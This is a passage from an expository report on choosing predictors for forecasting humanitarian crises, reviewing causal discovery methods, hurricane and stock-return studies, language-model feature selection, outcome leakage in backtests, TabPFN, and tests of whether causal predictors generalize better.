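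The result depends on how well the data measure drought. If the drought index has a correlation of only 0.8 with the real severity, its correlations with prices and displacement fall to 0.64 and 0.56. The partial correlation between prices and displacement, given the index, is then 0.32 instead of zero, and with enough data the algorithm keeps prices as a predictor. Prices don't cause displacement here, but keeping them improves the forecast because they carry information about the drought that the index misses.

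### The steps of the algorithm

Bühlmann, Kalisch and Maathuis (2009), in *Variable selection in high-dimensional linear models*, describe a simplified version for choosing predictors, called PC-simple:

1. Drop every candidate that has no correlation with the outcome.
2. For each remaining predictor, calculate its partial correlation with the outcome given each of the other remaining predictors in turn. Drop it if any of these is zero.
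3. Repeat the test with every pair of other predictors held fixed, then every group of three, and so on.
4. Stop when too few predictors remain to form a larger group.

The full PC algorithm also tests the predictors against each other and tries to determine the direction of each link. PC-simple skips both steps, which makes it fast enough for thousands of predictors, but it cannot distinguish causes of the outcome from its symptoms. Forecasters partly solve this by using only earlier values as predictors, since June's hunger cannot affect January's prices, but a symptom of January's hunger can still be mistaken for a cause of June's hunger.

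Step 3 can take many tests. With 20 predictors left, each one can be tested while holding fixed any of 171 pairs or 969 groups of three of the others. A variant for time series, PC₁, holds fixed only the strongest other predictor in the second round, the two strongest in the third, and so on, so each predictor needs one test per round. PCMCI runs PC₁, then retests each link while also holding fixed the predictor's own causes. This removes false links that arise when both series change slowly. The Granger test that Balashankar and colleagues applied to news phrases held only past hunger fixed, so two phrases that always rise together could both pass.

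### What 40 cases can show

In real data, a partial correlation is almost never exactly zero, so the algorithm drops a predictor when chance could easily have produced its partial correlation. The table shows how large a partial correlation must be to differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level.

| Independent cases | Predictors held fixed | Smallest significant partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
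| 10 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.14 |

With 40 cases, a predictor with a true partial correlation of 0.2 fails a 5 percent significance test about three times in four. Yet it would improve the forecast, by the earlier rule that effects above 0.16 are worth keeping at this sample size. The test is therefore stricter than a forecaster needs, and analysts can instead tune the significance level, as they would the penalty in the lasso.

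Like the Granger test on news phrases, this test is too lenient when rows are related. If 10,000 rows contain only as much information as 200 independent cases, a useless predictor will pass about 78 percent of the time.

### Assumptions that humanitarian data break

The algorithm finds the right predictors only under certain assumptions, which *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) defines for time series. One is causal sufficiency, which means that no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones. Seven of the nine methods the paper compares depend on it, including Granger causality and PCMCI. *Causal Machine Learning for Sustainable Agroecosystems* (Sitokonstantinou, Díaz Salas-Porras and colleagues, 2024) calls it the core assumption of causal discovery. Humanitarian data rarely meet it. For example, an armed group's decision to blockade a town can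 raise food prices and make people flee, but no dataset records the decision in advance.

PC-simple can drop a useful predictor when a cause is unmeasured, as in this example adapted from Bühlmann and colleagues. January's hunger, which nobody has measured, affects both June's hunger and January's clinic admissions. Admissions also depend on the number of clinics. That number has no correlation with June's hunger, so PC-simple drops it in the first step and keeps admissions, which are a symptom of January's hunger. But the number of clinics would have improved the forecast, because it belongs to the Markov blanket of January's hunger. If every effect has a size of 1 and every source of variation has a variance of 1, the average squared error is 1.67 with admissions alone and 1.50 with both predictors.

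The algorithm also assumes faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel each other. Suppose drought increases hunger but also brings aid, which reduces hunger by the same amount. Drought then has no correlation with hunger, so the algorithm drops a true cause in its first step. Bühlmann and colleagues prove that effects with arbitrary sizes almost never cancel exactly. Aid agencies, however, try to match aid to need, so effects can cancel by design, and with 40 cases a near match is enough to make the algorithm miss the correlation between drought and hunger.

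Causal stationarity means that causal relations stay the same over time. An analyst who pools data from several places must also assume that those places share the same causal relations. Tárraga Habas, Ronco and colleagues (2022), in *Inspecting the link between climate and human displacement with Explainable AI*, applied PCMCI to drought displacement in Somalia, district by district. In some districts, dying vegetation and falling cattle prices appeared to drive displacement, while in others the method found no causal link. A follow-up study of three districts from 2016 to 2023 also found that causes differed between them. Its code and data are in *Causal4Migrations*, a repository from the IPL-UV laboratory at the University of Valencia.

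The graphs may differ between districts because the causes do, in which case analysts cannot pool districts to get more cases. But they may also differ because eight years in one district include only a few droughts, and a test with so few will miss many real links. The differences between the graphs do not show which explanation is right.

Long records are also unusual. The UN refugee agency found about ten years of displacement data for Somalia, an amount that Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz describe as rarely available.

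Some predictors cannot be tested even with long records, because they hardly vary. Machefer and colleagues estimated how much various shocks raise the probability of a food crisis three months later by comparing each district with itself over time. They could not estimate the effect of a national risk index, which changes too slowly, or of the number of displaced people, which they had only for whole countries. The risk index was the second most important predictor in their forecasting model. The most important, the level of food prices, had no detectable effect. Conflict events ranked last in the model but had clear effects. An unusually violent month raised the probability of crisis by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Keeping only predictors with a demonstrated effect would have removed the model's two most important predictors.

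A variable can also matter to the outcome and still add little to a forecast. *Societal determinants of flood-induced displacement* (Vestby, Schutte and colleagues, 2024) studied floods worldwide from 2000 to 2018. Floods could displace many more people in places that were poorer, less democratic or in armed conflict, but these factors barely improved predictions for new floods.

Feedback is also a problem, because most of these algorithms produce graphs without loops. *Climate Variability Modulates the Impact of Price Spikes on Food Insecurity* (2026) describes how price spikes can affect displacement and livelihoods, which later affect markets. A graph can represent this loop without containing one if it has a separate entry for each variable in each month, so that prices in March affect displacement in April, which affects prices in May. This works only when the data are frequent enough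 to show which change came first. FEWS NET updates its data every four months, and a whole cycle may pass between two updates.

### Typhoons in the Pacific

Tropical storms suit these algorithms much better than famines do, because there are hundreds of separate storms, weather records describe each one every few hours, and the same physics governs them all. Ganesh S., Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Robust Features for Machine Learning Applications Using Multidata Causal Discovery*, forecast the strength of 260 typhoons in the western Pacific one day ahead. They used 234 series, such as humidity at different heights, each at 17 earlier times, for a total of 3,978 inputs. They trained on 150 storms, used 55 to choose settings and tested on 55 storms from recent years.

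They pooled the training storms and ran PC₁ on those alone to find a single list of inputs. They then compared that list with others, using linear regression and random forests. The scores below are R² for maximum wind speed, the share of its variation that the forecasts account for. A score of zero means the forecasts are no better than always forecasting the average.

| How they chose the inputs | Model | Inputs | Training | Validation | Test |
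|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | Linear | 3,978 | 0.98 | −10.85 | −0.01 |
| At random | Linear | 130 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Correlation | Linear | 40 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Random-forest importance | Linear | 420 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| PC₁ | Linear | 31 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| No selection | Forest | 3,978 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Correlation | Forest | 560 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
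| PC₁ | Forest | 17 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The regression on all the inputs overfitted severely. Most of the improvement came from using fewer inputs, since 130 chosen at random raised the test score from about zero to 0.75. Choosing inputs with PC₁ raised it by another 0.05. The random forest, which already averages out much of its overfitting, did about as well with all the inputs as with the 17 chosen by PC₁.

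PC₁ beat ranking by correlation in the linear model, though not for every target. Correlation tends to pick many near-copies of one measurement, such as rising air at neighbouring heights, whereas PC₁ drops a near-copy once it has kept the original. For the storm's central pressure, the regression with inputs chosen by correlation scored 0.92 on the test data, against 0.89 for PC₁, but it needed 440 inputs instead of 17.

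Unlike the studies of war and displacement, this study also compared the methods using equal numbers of inputs. With fewer than about 50 inputs, those chosen by PC₁ gave better forecasts than those chosen by random-forest importance. With more inputs, the two methods performed nearly equally well.

Better forecasts do not show that the chosen inputs are causes. PC₁ tended to select air flowing together near the surface and apart at the top of the storm, and dropped the rising air in between. Ganesh S. and colleagues count this as a success, because the flows above and below make the air rise. But they say that rising air can strengthen the storm, which would make it the more direct cause. They acknowledge that some important variables may be unmeasured, in which case some of the selected inputs would not be causes.

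### Hurricanes in the Atlantic

In the follow-up study, *Multidata Causal Discovery for Statistical Hurricane Intensity Forecasting*, Ganesh S., Tam and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the Statistical Hurricane Intensity Prediction Scheme (SHIPS), which the US National Hurricane Center already uses. They used 247 Atlantic storms and 214 candidate predictors to forecast the change in wind speed over one to five days, so a model can't score well just by repeating the storm's current wind speed.

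They set aside 31 storms for the final test, almost all from 2020 and 2021, and divided the other 216 into seven folds, with all the data from each storm in the same fold. In each round they ran the algorithm on about 184 storms at 24 significance levels, from 0.01 to 60 percent. They fitted a linear regression to each resulting list of predictors and kept the one that did best on the 32 or so storms left out. The wide range of significance levels matters because a 5 percent level can discard useful predictors. They compared the results with ranking by correlation, ranking by random-forest importance and no selection.

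Six predictors appeared in at least four of the seven best lists and were not yet part of SHIPS. They describe wind shear (the change of wind with height), humidity near the surface, and the rotation of the air around the storm. Ganesh S. and colleagues then added these six to 21 existing SHIPS predictors, in a linear regression and in a neural network. They chart the test scores by lead time, with these results:

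| Lead time | Causal lists compared with the other methods | Six predictors added to the regression | Six predictors added to the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24, 48 and 72 hours | Highest median score | Better | Better |
| 96 hours | No advantage | Worse | Better |
| 120 hours | No advantage | Worse, with R² below zero | Better |

Causal selection therefore helped for up to three days. Each median summarizes seven models trained on overlapping sets of storms and tested on the same 31 storms, so the spread of the scores does not show how the ranking would change with other storms. The causal lists also led to fewer very large errors than ranking by correlation, although their scores varied slightly more.

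The operational test was stricter because it used only information forecasters would have had at the time. The team screened the six predictors with the usual SHIPS procedure, using storms from 1982 to 2021. A new predictor had to increase the variation the model accounts for by at least 0.2 percent and keep a clearly significant weight at five or more forecast times. Three of the six passed, one each for shear, humidity and rotation.

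The team added these three to the 28 predictors in the 2025 version of SHIPS and made forecasts for storms from 2022 to 2024. The sample fell from 794 forecasts at 12 hours to 114 at seven days because many storms had ended by then. Errors fell at every lead time, and most at five to seven days, where the improvement was significant at the 90 percent level.

These gains came at long lead times, unlike the earlier gains at short lead times. Ganesh S. and colleagues attribute the difference to the weather forecasts that SHIPS uses along the storm's expected path, which the research models did not have. The operational test is good evidence that the algorithm found useful predictors that experts had not put into SHIPS. But it did not compare them with three predictors chosen another way, so it gives no direct evidence that choosing by cause was better.

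The method depends on having many episodes. The six or so famines of the past fifteen years could not even fill seven folds.

### Stock returns in calm and crisis

Financial markets let researchers test whether causal predictors still forecast well when conditions change. Oliveira, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Inspired Models for Financial Time Series Forecasting*, forecast the monthly return of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US stocks, using economic indicators from 2000 to 2022. Each month they chose the predictors again, fitted a linear regression to all earlier months and forecast the next month's return.

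Three causal methods supplied the lists of predictors. The first tested each indicator for Granger causality with the others held fixed. The second, DYNOTEARS, estimates all the links between the variables at once, with a lasso-type penalty. The third, VAR-LiNGAM, uses the shape of the noise to infer the direction of each link. The non-causal benchmark was a stepwise search, which adds or removes predictors according to their effect on the error. Errors are in percentage points of monthly return.

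| Method | Average error, calm | Average error, crisis | Increase | RMSE, calm | RMSE, crisis | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 3.39 | 4.80 | 42% | 4.62 | 6.64 | 44% |
| Granger | 3.52 | 4.98 | 41% | 4.84 | 6.93 | 43% |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 3.19 | 4.52 | 42% | 4.41 | 6.29 | 43% |
| Stepwise search | 6.22 | 9.74 | 57% | 11.97 | 13.61 | 14% |

The causal lists had smaller errors in both calm periods and crises. Their average error also rose less in crises, which Oliveira and colleagues take as a sign that the lists generalize better. RMSE rose less for the stepwise search, because it was already so inaccurate in calm periods that it had little room to get worse.

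Oliveira and colleagues include no simple baseline, but a rough one can be calculated from the fund's average return and its Sharpe ratio, which is the return divided by its standard deviation. These figures imply that monthly returns had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points in calm periods and 6.4 in crises. Always forecasting the average return would give an RMSE of about that size, so the causal models did about as well as a forecast with no predictors. They beat the stepwise search mostly because it overfitted badly. DYNOTEARS did choose similar predictors from month to month, while the stepwise list kept changing, as happens when a search picks up chance patterns.

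Two other methods were of little use. A version of invariant causal prediction for time series never selected any predictors, perhaps because the financial crisis affected returns directly, which violates one of the method's assumptions. PCMCI took about two weeks to process roughly 200 months of data on 136 predictors.

### Hunger in Ugandan households

Mwebaze, Okori and Quinn (2010) applied causal discovery to hunger in *Causal Structure Learning for Famine Prediction*, using a survey of 5,404 Ugandan households. They counted a household as being in famine if it had less than 1,800 kilocalories per person per day, a much looser definition than the IPC's. They removed households with missing values, leaving 3,094, and kept 12 candidate predictors, such as land, livestock and distance to the main road.

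A feature-selection method first found which variables were directly linked. Six algorithms, including PC, then voted on the direction of each link, and they often disagreed. Two voted that land affects hunger and three that hunger affects land, with one algorithm voting for both. Three of the six found no causes of hunger.

At least one of the resulting links is probably backwards. In the committee's results, hunger affects how much food a household produces for its own use. But Mwebaze and colleagues calculated each household's calories from the crops it produced, so production must affect their measure of hunger. They explain the link by saying that hungry families sell crops to build up savings, but the way they calculated hunger is a simpler explanation.

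They then trained six kinds of model to predict hunger, using either all the predictors or one of three shorter lists. The algorithms chose one list, the researchers chose another from their own knowledge, and the third combined both sources. All three lists predicted about as well as the full set, which could make future surveys cheaper. The test provides little evidence about overfitting, because there was little to prevent with 12 predictors and thousands of households. The researchers had also run the algorithms on every household, including those in the later test set, although this leak probably had a small effect with so many households.

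Mwebaze and colleagues expected the shorter lists to be more reliable after a change such as the arrival of food aid, but they did not test this. Their lists also include effects of hunger as well as causes, and the effects are the predictors most likely to become unreliable after such a change.

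## Drawing prior knowledge from pretrained models

Causal discovery algorithms look for links in the same table that later trains the forecast, and a table with six famines provides little evidence of them. A pretrained model adds information from the other data it was trained on. Forecasters can use a language model, trained on a huge body of text, to rate predictors by their names alone, or a tabular foundation model, trained on many artificial tables, to forecast directly from a small real one.

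### Selecting predictors by name

Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, tested three ways of choosing predictors with a language model:

- **Scoring.** The analyst submits one predictor at a time, with the name of the outcome, and the model returns a number between 0 and 1. The analyst keeps the predictors with the highest scores.
- **Ranking.** The analyst submits the whole list at once and asks for it back in order of importance.
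- **Sequential selection.** The model names one predictor at a time. After each choice, the analyst trains a forecasting model on the list so far and adds its cross-validated score to the next request.

Scoring and ranking use no outcome data, so a chance correlation in the table cannot put a useless predictor on the list. Sequential selection loses part of this protection because the cross-validated scores depend on the outcomes. Scoring, however, treats each predictor separately, so it can give high scores to both maize and sorghum prices even if the second adds almost nothing to the first.

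Jeong and colleagues compared the methods with the lasso and nine other statistical selectors on 14 small datasets about subjects such as credit, diabetes and house prices. With GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, all three methods were about as good as the best statistical selectors, and on most datasets they were hard to tell apart. Smaller models were unreliable, and the smallest did little better than random selection on a dataset about basketball players. GPT-4 also did well on the four datasets that appeared after the models' training data ended, even though it could not have learned from published analyses of them.

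Those tests provide little evidence about forecasting with few episodes. The rows were mostly separate people, cars or houses, and some of the larger datasets in a second experiment had more than 60,000 training cases. With so many cases, the lasso rarely picks a predictor by chance, so ignoring the outcomes brings little advantage. Ignoring them should help far more with 40 cases and 95 candidate predictors, where chance correlations are strong.

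### Hiding the names

*When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (Memar, Wang and Agah, October 2026) is a more controlled comparison. The researchers used 18 public datasets and kept six for the final test. They gave the language models the predictors' names and summary statistics, such as the mean and range, but no individual rows. They also trained a copy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, further on ten of the other datasets, rewarding it for short lists of predictors that forecast well. They then used every list with the same kind of gradient-boosted trees.

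| How the list was chosen | Predictors kept | ROC area (three classification tasks) | R² (three numerical tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with further training | 33% | 0.799 | 0.596 |
| Importance in boosted trees, training rows only | 33% | 0.890 | 0.646 |
| Lasso, training rows only | 33% | 0.877 | 0.631 |

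The last two rows are the fair comparison with the further-trained Qwen, because the lists are about the same length and the statistical selectors saw no test data. The statistical selectors beat that model on five of the six datasets in all five random splits. The larger Llama model did much better than Qwen, but it kept almost twice as many predictors, and Memar and colleagues did not run the statistical selectors on training data alone with lists that long. Both language models date from 2024. Since larger models selected better in the earlier tests, current ones may close some of the gap.

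To find out what the column names contribute, Memar and colleagues ran Qwen on each dataset three times: with the real names, with meaningless labels, and with the real names shuffled among the columns. They required the same number of predictors each time, because changing the names can also change how many Qwen picks. The real names raised the average R² on the numerical tasks from 0.359 with meaningless labels to 0.556. Most of that gain came from one dataset on Parkinson's disease, where R² rose from 0.296 to 0.712. On the classification tasks, the average ROC area rose only from 0.759 to 0.775.

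Wrong column names can harm predictions more than missing names. On house prices, shuffling the names reduced R² from 0.886 to 0.542 because Qwen relied on them, even though the summary statistics stayed with their true columns. A humanitarian database could cause a similar error if a column called "food prices" recorded prices only in the capital.

The experiment probably understates how much names help a forecaster, because Memar and colleagues also hid the name of the outcome. Someone choosing predictors of famine would tell the model that famine is the outcome.

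### When the training text contains the outcome

A language model trained in 2026 has probably processed thousands of articles about the famines in Sudan and Gaza. If an analyst asks it to "forecast" hunger there in 2024, a good answer may come from those articles. Holding out the test years does not prevent this leakage, because the information entered the model before the analyst split the data.

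Even partial memory of an outcome can distort a test of a model's forecasts. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes a leaked forecast as a weighted average of the outcome, with weight w, and the forecast the model would have made without leakage, with weight 1 − w. Leakage then reduces the Brier penalty by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose a model without leakage gives a famine a 20 percent chance and the famine happens, for a penalty of 0.64. If w is one half, the forecast rises to 60 percent and the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.16. For a long-running crisis that the model would rate at 95 percent without leakage, the penalty is only 0.0025, so memory can hardly improve it. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on surprising events, which early-warning systems are meant to catch.

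Telling a model to ignore what happened after a certain date does not solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models questions from forecasting tournaments, some settled before the models' training ended and some after. The models did much better on the earlier questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48 percent of that gap overall, but only a third of it on politics and geopolitics. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, so reading it would not have revealed the leak.

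Some of the remaining gap may come from recent background knowledge rather than leakage. Li and colleagues point to questions from late 2024, on which a model trained up to January 2025 had a Brier score of 0.136, against 0.204 for one trained up to September 2024. But the first model also had more recent background on those questions. Zhang and Stadie show how much this can matter. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after each model's training ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers, and four of the five still did significantly better on the older half. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores and outcomes alone cannot separate skill, recent background and leakage, however many questions there are.

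Measuring leakage requires an outside reference, and Zhang and Stadie propose two. The first is the date on which the model's training ended. Background knowledge fades gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at that date, so a sudden drop in accuracy there indicates leakage. The second is another model whose training ended before the whole test period. If its accuracy changes over time as the first model's would without leakage, any extra advantage the first model has on the older questions is leakage.

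They tested both ideas by deliberately leaking outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), except that only one copy's text stated how the test questions had turned out. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The method found a jump at the right date in the copy with the leak and none in the other.

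The tests found one clear signal when applied to commercial models. GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at the end of its training in December 2025, measured against forecasts that related models had made in real time. Comparisons with unrelated models found no significant jump for GPT-5.5 or three other models, but they would have missed leaks below about 0.05. These methods also need hundreds of questions, and there are far fewer famines or new wars than that.

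### Keeping the outcome out of a test

With few episodes, excluding the leak is more realistic than measuring it. An analyst can do so in four steps:

1. Treat the model's release date as the end of its knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that models can contain information from up to a few months after their stated cutoff.
2. Fix the version of the model, the wording of the request and, if the model only selects predictors, the resulting list.
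3. Switch off web search, or give the model a saved archive. Filtering search results by date is not enough, because pages carry unreliable dates and later information gets through, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains.
4. Score only outcomes after the release date, and score the simple baselines on the same cases.

Testing a language model only on events after its release shortens the test period. By the end of 2025, a model released at the start of that year could be tested on only two famine declarations, in Gaza and Sudan. An older model allows a longer test period, but the result describes a model that nobody would choose to use today.

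A language model that only selects predictors can leak less information about the test period than one that makes the forecasts, because a separate model still has to learn from the training years how each predictor relates to hunger. But its choice of predictors can still reflect hindsight. A language model trained on reports from 2025 would probably rank aid blockades high, which would inflate the measured accuracy in a test on Gaza.

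### Language models as forecasters of conflict

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested whether two language models could predict if conflict deaths in a country would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level in the next 30 days. The test had 660 cases from 22 countries, and deaths rose that much in 132 of them. In the first version, the models received only the country's name and the dates. In the second, they also received the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months.

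| Forecast | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 11 measures of recent violence | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, country and dates only | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 0.333 |
| Escalation in every case | 0.333 |
| Escalation wherever deaths had just risen by more than 30 percent | 0.306 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with event counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.168 |

The score for recent rises in deaths is a total calculated from Nemkova's results for three groups of countries. A true persistence baseline would never forecast an escalation and would score zero.

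Llama forecast an escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language news per conflict event, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o forecast none in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed all five that occurred. In these countries, the models' forecasts reflected the country's reputation and carried no information about the particular month. Nemkova did not separate cases from before and after the end of the models' training, but any leak of outcomes into the training data should have raised the language models' scores, and they still did worse than the regression.

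The comparison is not quite even, because the regression used recent deaths as well as event counts, while the language models had only event counts from a slightly earlier period. Logistic regression did not do much better than forecasting escalation every time, so this is a hard task for any method.

Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave Llama much more, including conflict statistics, economic indicators and the forecasts of two tree-based models. On 310 cases from five countries, it scored 0.278 in a single pass. The researchers then had it review each forecast, classify the main doubt about it, such as conflicting sources, and follow a fixed instruction for that kind of doubt. This raised the score to 0.379. But 21 percent of the cases were escalations, so forecasting escalation every time would score 0.347, which is within the best version's confidence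 interval (0.322 to 0.436).

Both tests used models from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. No comparable tests of language models seem to exist for food crises or displacement, so the evidence on direct forecasting comes only from tests on conflict.

### A network trained on artificial tables

TabPFN, the best-known tabular foundation model, works with the numbers in a table instead of the meaning of its columns. Its developers trained the first version once, on synthetic datasets. According to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), these came from randomly drawn structural causal models, with simple structures more likely than complicated ones. Training works roughly as follows:

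1. A program draws a random set of equations and uses it to generate a table.
2. It hides the outcome in some of the rows.
3. The network receives the complete rows and forecasts the hidden outcomes.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, then starts again with a new table.

To use the finished network, an analyst supplies a real table with known outcomes and the rows to forecast, and the weights stay fixed. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), the second version compares rows with each other and predictors with each other, and bases its forecasts on those comparisons.

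This procedure amounts to a prior, a set of assumptions about which relations are likely before seeing the data. Many sets of equations could have produced a small real table. TabPFN approximates the average of their forecasts, giving more weight to equations that are more likely under the prior and fit the rows better. The exact weighted average would have the lowest mean error over all the synthetic tables.

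If every synthetic table resembled the earlier example of many weak effects, the network would learn to shrink each estimated weight as much as the best ridge penalty does, without the analyst having to choose the penalty. TabPFN trains on far more varied synthetic tables, so it can also represent curved relationships and combinations of predictors, with less freedom to fit noise than a random forest trained from scratch.

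The most recent results on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets selected from 1,053 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), are strong. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a slower variant of the September 2026 version ranks first both overall and on the 36 smallest datasets, where the standard version ranks third. On the full benchmark, the standard version is rated 235 points above the model released in May. TabArena uses a chess-style rating scale, on which a lead of that size means winning about four comparisons in five.

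Those datasets all have at least 500 training rows, but a hunger table with many more rows can contain fewer than 500 independent cases. TabPFN can detect that rows are related only if its synthetic training tables included related rows. Otherwise, it will treat 400 rows from one drought as 400 independent observations and shrink too little. However, a network trained only on synthetic tables has had no historical data in its training, so it can't have memorized how a famine ended. Foundation models trained on real tables don't have this advantage.

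### Does the prior replace selection?

A built-in prior reduces the need to drop useless predictors, because the network has learned from its synthetic tables how much weight to give a weak relation in a small sample. There is little direct evidence on selection. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (2026) compares several treatments of the predictors before they reach TabPFN. TabPFN's third version had an average score of 0.9059 after selection using the outcomes, and the same score after two much milder filters. For each of six other models, the scores under the three filters also matched to four decimals. The most likely reason is that all three filters removed the same few columns or none, in which case the comparison does not test selection.

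The same table does show that newer versions have less need for additional constructed predictors. A package that adds them raised the first version's score from 0.843 to 0.877 but lowered the third version's from 0.906 to 0.887.

TabPFN is trained on tables generated by causal models, but this does not make it prefer causes as predictors. The tables can contain effects of the outcome as well as causes, and training rewards the use of any column that improves the forecast. In *Entangled by Design*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in which one group of predictors caused the outcome and another only shared a hidden cause with it. The second group also shifted from place to place. They measured how much the forecasts changed when they replaced each group's values in turn with values from elsewhere.

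When the non-causal predictors had the stronger relation to the outcome, TabPFN's forecasts reacted 5.8 times as much to them as to the causes, compared with 3.6 times for ridge regression. More data increased this imbalance, because extra rows from the same places repeat the misleading relation. In a comparable setting, going from 16 to 512 rows raised TabPFN's ratio from 3.1 to nearly 5. When the causes had the stronger relation, TabPFN usually relied on them more than ridge regression did.

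Vlontzos and colleagues then added a copy of each training row in which the non-causal values came from another place and the outcome stayed the same. TabPFN's ratio fell from 5.8 to 0.07. The method requires the analyst to know or estimate which columns are non-causal. It did not improve the forecasts, as the error in new places went from 3.49 to 3.54. Drawing equal numbers of rows from each place reduced the error to 3.18, although TabPFN still reacted about twice as much to the non-causal predictors as to the causes.

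## Tests in which using every predictor did better

When Vlontzos and colleagues stopped TabPFN from relying on non-causal predictors, its forecasts for new places did not improve. They used artificial data, but the largest test on real data gave a similar result. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that use only causes with models that use every predictor, in 16 prediction tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Models with every predictor had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. This was true for new people from the groups in the training data and for a group the models had never seen.

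### Sixteen tasks, each with a group held out

Nastl and Hardt took 14 tasks from an existing benchmark for distribution shift and added two. Each task is to answer a yes-or-no question about a person, a patient, a student or a college. These nine show the range of questions.

| Question | Rows | All predictors | Arguably causal | Causal | Group held out for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the person vote for president? | 8,280 | 54 | 36 | 8 | The US South |
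| Did the intensive-care patient die in hospital? | 23,944 | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | Patients on Medicare |
| Is the child's blood lead level too high? | 27,499 | 7 | 6 | 5 | Poorer families |
| Is household income at least three times the poverty line? | 39,720 | 54 | 43 | 15 | Non-citizens |
| Do few of the college's students finish their degrees? | 124,699 | 118 | 34 | 11 | Other types of college |
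| Does the family receive food stamps? | 840,582 | 28 | 25 | 12 | One region of the South |
| Does the person have diabetes? | 1,444,176 | 25 | 17 | 4 | People who are not white |
| Does the person earn at least $56,000? | 1,664,500 | 23 | 15 | 4 | New England |
| Does the person have public health insurance? | 5,916,565 | 19 | 16 | 8 | People with disabilities |

Nastl and Hardt sorted the predictors by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a predictor causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. The "arguably causal" list adds predictors whose effect is plausible but uncertain, and those that may be both a cause and an effect of the outcome. For diabetes, the causal list contains education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also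 cause weight gain. High blood pressure is on neither list, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

For each list, they trained boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed to withstand distribution shift, about 42,000 models in all. They chose the settings using data from the training groups only, so the held-out group did not influence the models.

### Accuracy in the new group

In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only the causal predictors did little better than always giving the most common answer. Models with the arguably causal predictors did better than those with only the causal ones in every task, and models with all the predictors did better still, again within the margin of error.

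The size of the advantage varied greatly. In Nastl and Hardt's charts for diabetes, accuracy in the new group ranges from roughly 82 percent for a forecast that nobody has diabetes to roughly 84 percent for the best model. For income, it ranges from about 60 to about 80 percent. Accuracy hides differences when one answer is much more common, as it is for diabetes, so Nastl and Hardt repeated the analysis with a measure that gives both answers equal weight and reached the same conclusion.

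If causes have a more stable relation to the outcome than other predictors do, models that use only causes should lose less accuracy in a new group. In the charts, accuracy falls by about 4 to 5 points for diabetes, 1 to 2 for unemployment and 2 to 8 for income. Models with every predictor lost significantly less than those with the causal list in 7 tasks. In 15 tasks, the losses with the full list and the arguably causal list were indistinguishable. The causal list had the smaller loss only for hospital deaths, because its models forecast that every patient would survive.

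Five tasks included predictors that are clearly effects of the outcome. Used alone, these predictors did no better than a constant forecast in the training groups, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new group. But adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new group in all five tasks.

Mistakes in sorting the predictors probably do not explain the result. Nastl and Hardt removed predictors from the causal list one at a time and added them to the arguably causal list one at a time. They also tried 500 random lists in each of 14 tasks. No shorter list clearly beat the full one, except in a task about whether students in an online learning program answer a problem correctly at the first attempt. There, leaving out the skill that the problem tested, such as rounding, raised accuracy in new schools, even though the skill is almost certainly a cause of a correct answer. The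 mix of skills differed sharply between schools, and the models had probably learned detailed rules for the mix in the training schools that did not carry over.

### Algorithms that look for causes or stable relations

Nastl and Hardt also tested five training methods inspired by causal theory on the eight tasks with enough data from at least two training groups. Invariant risk minimization, for example, tries to combine the predictors so that the same final rule is best in every training group. Risk extrapolation penalizes a model whose error differs between training groups. None of the five did better than an ordinary model using the arguably causal predictors.

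Causal discovery algorithms rarely found any causes. Invariant causal prediction could run on six tasks. It rejected every set of predictors in four, returned an empty list in one, and identified causes only for unemployment. The test detects even small differences between groups when the sample is large, so a relation that was only nearly stable could fail on the income task, which had 121,154 rows.

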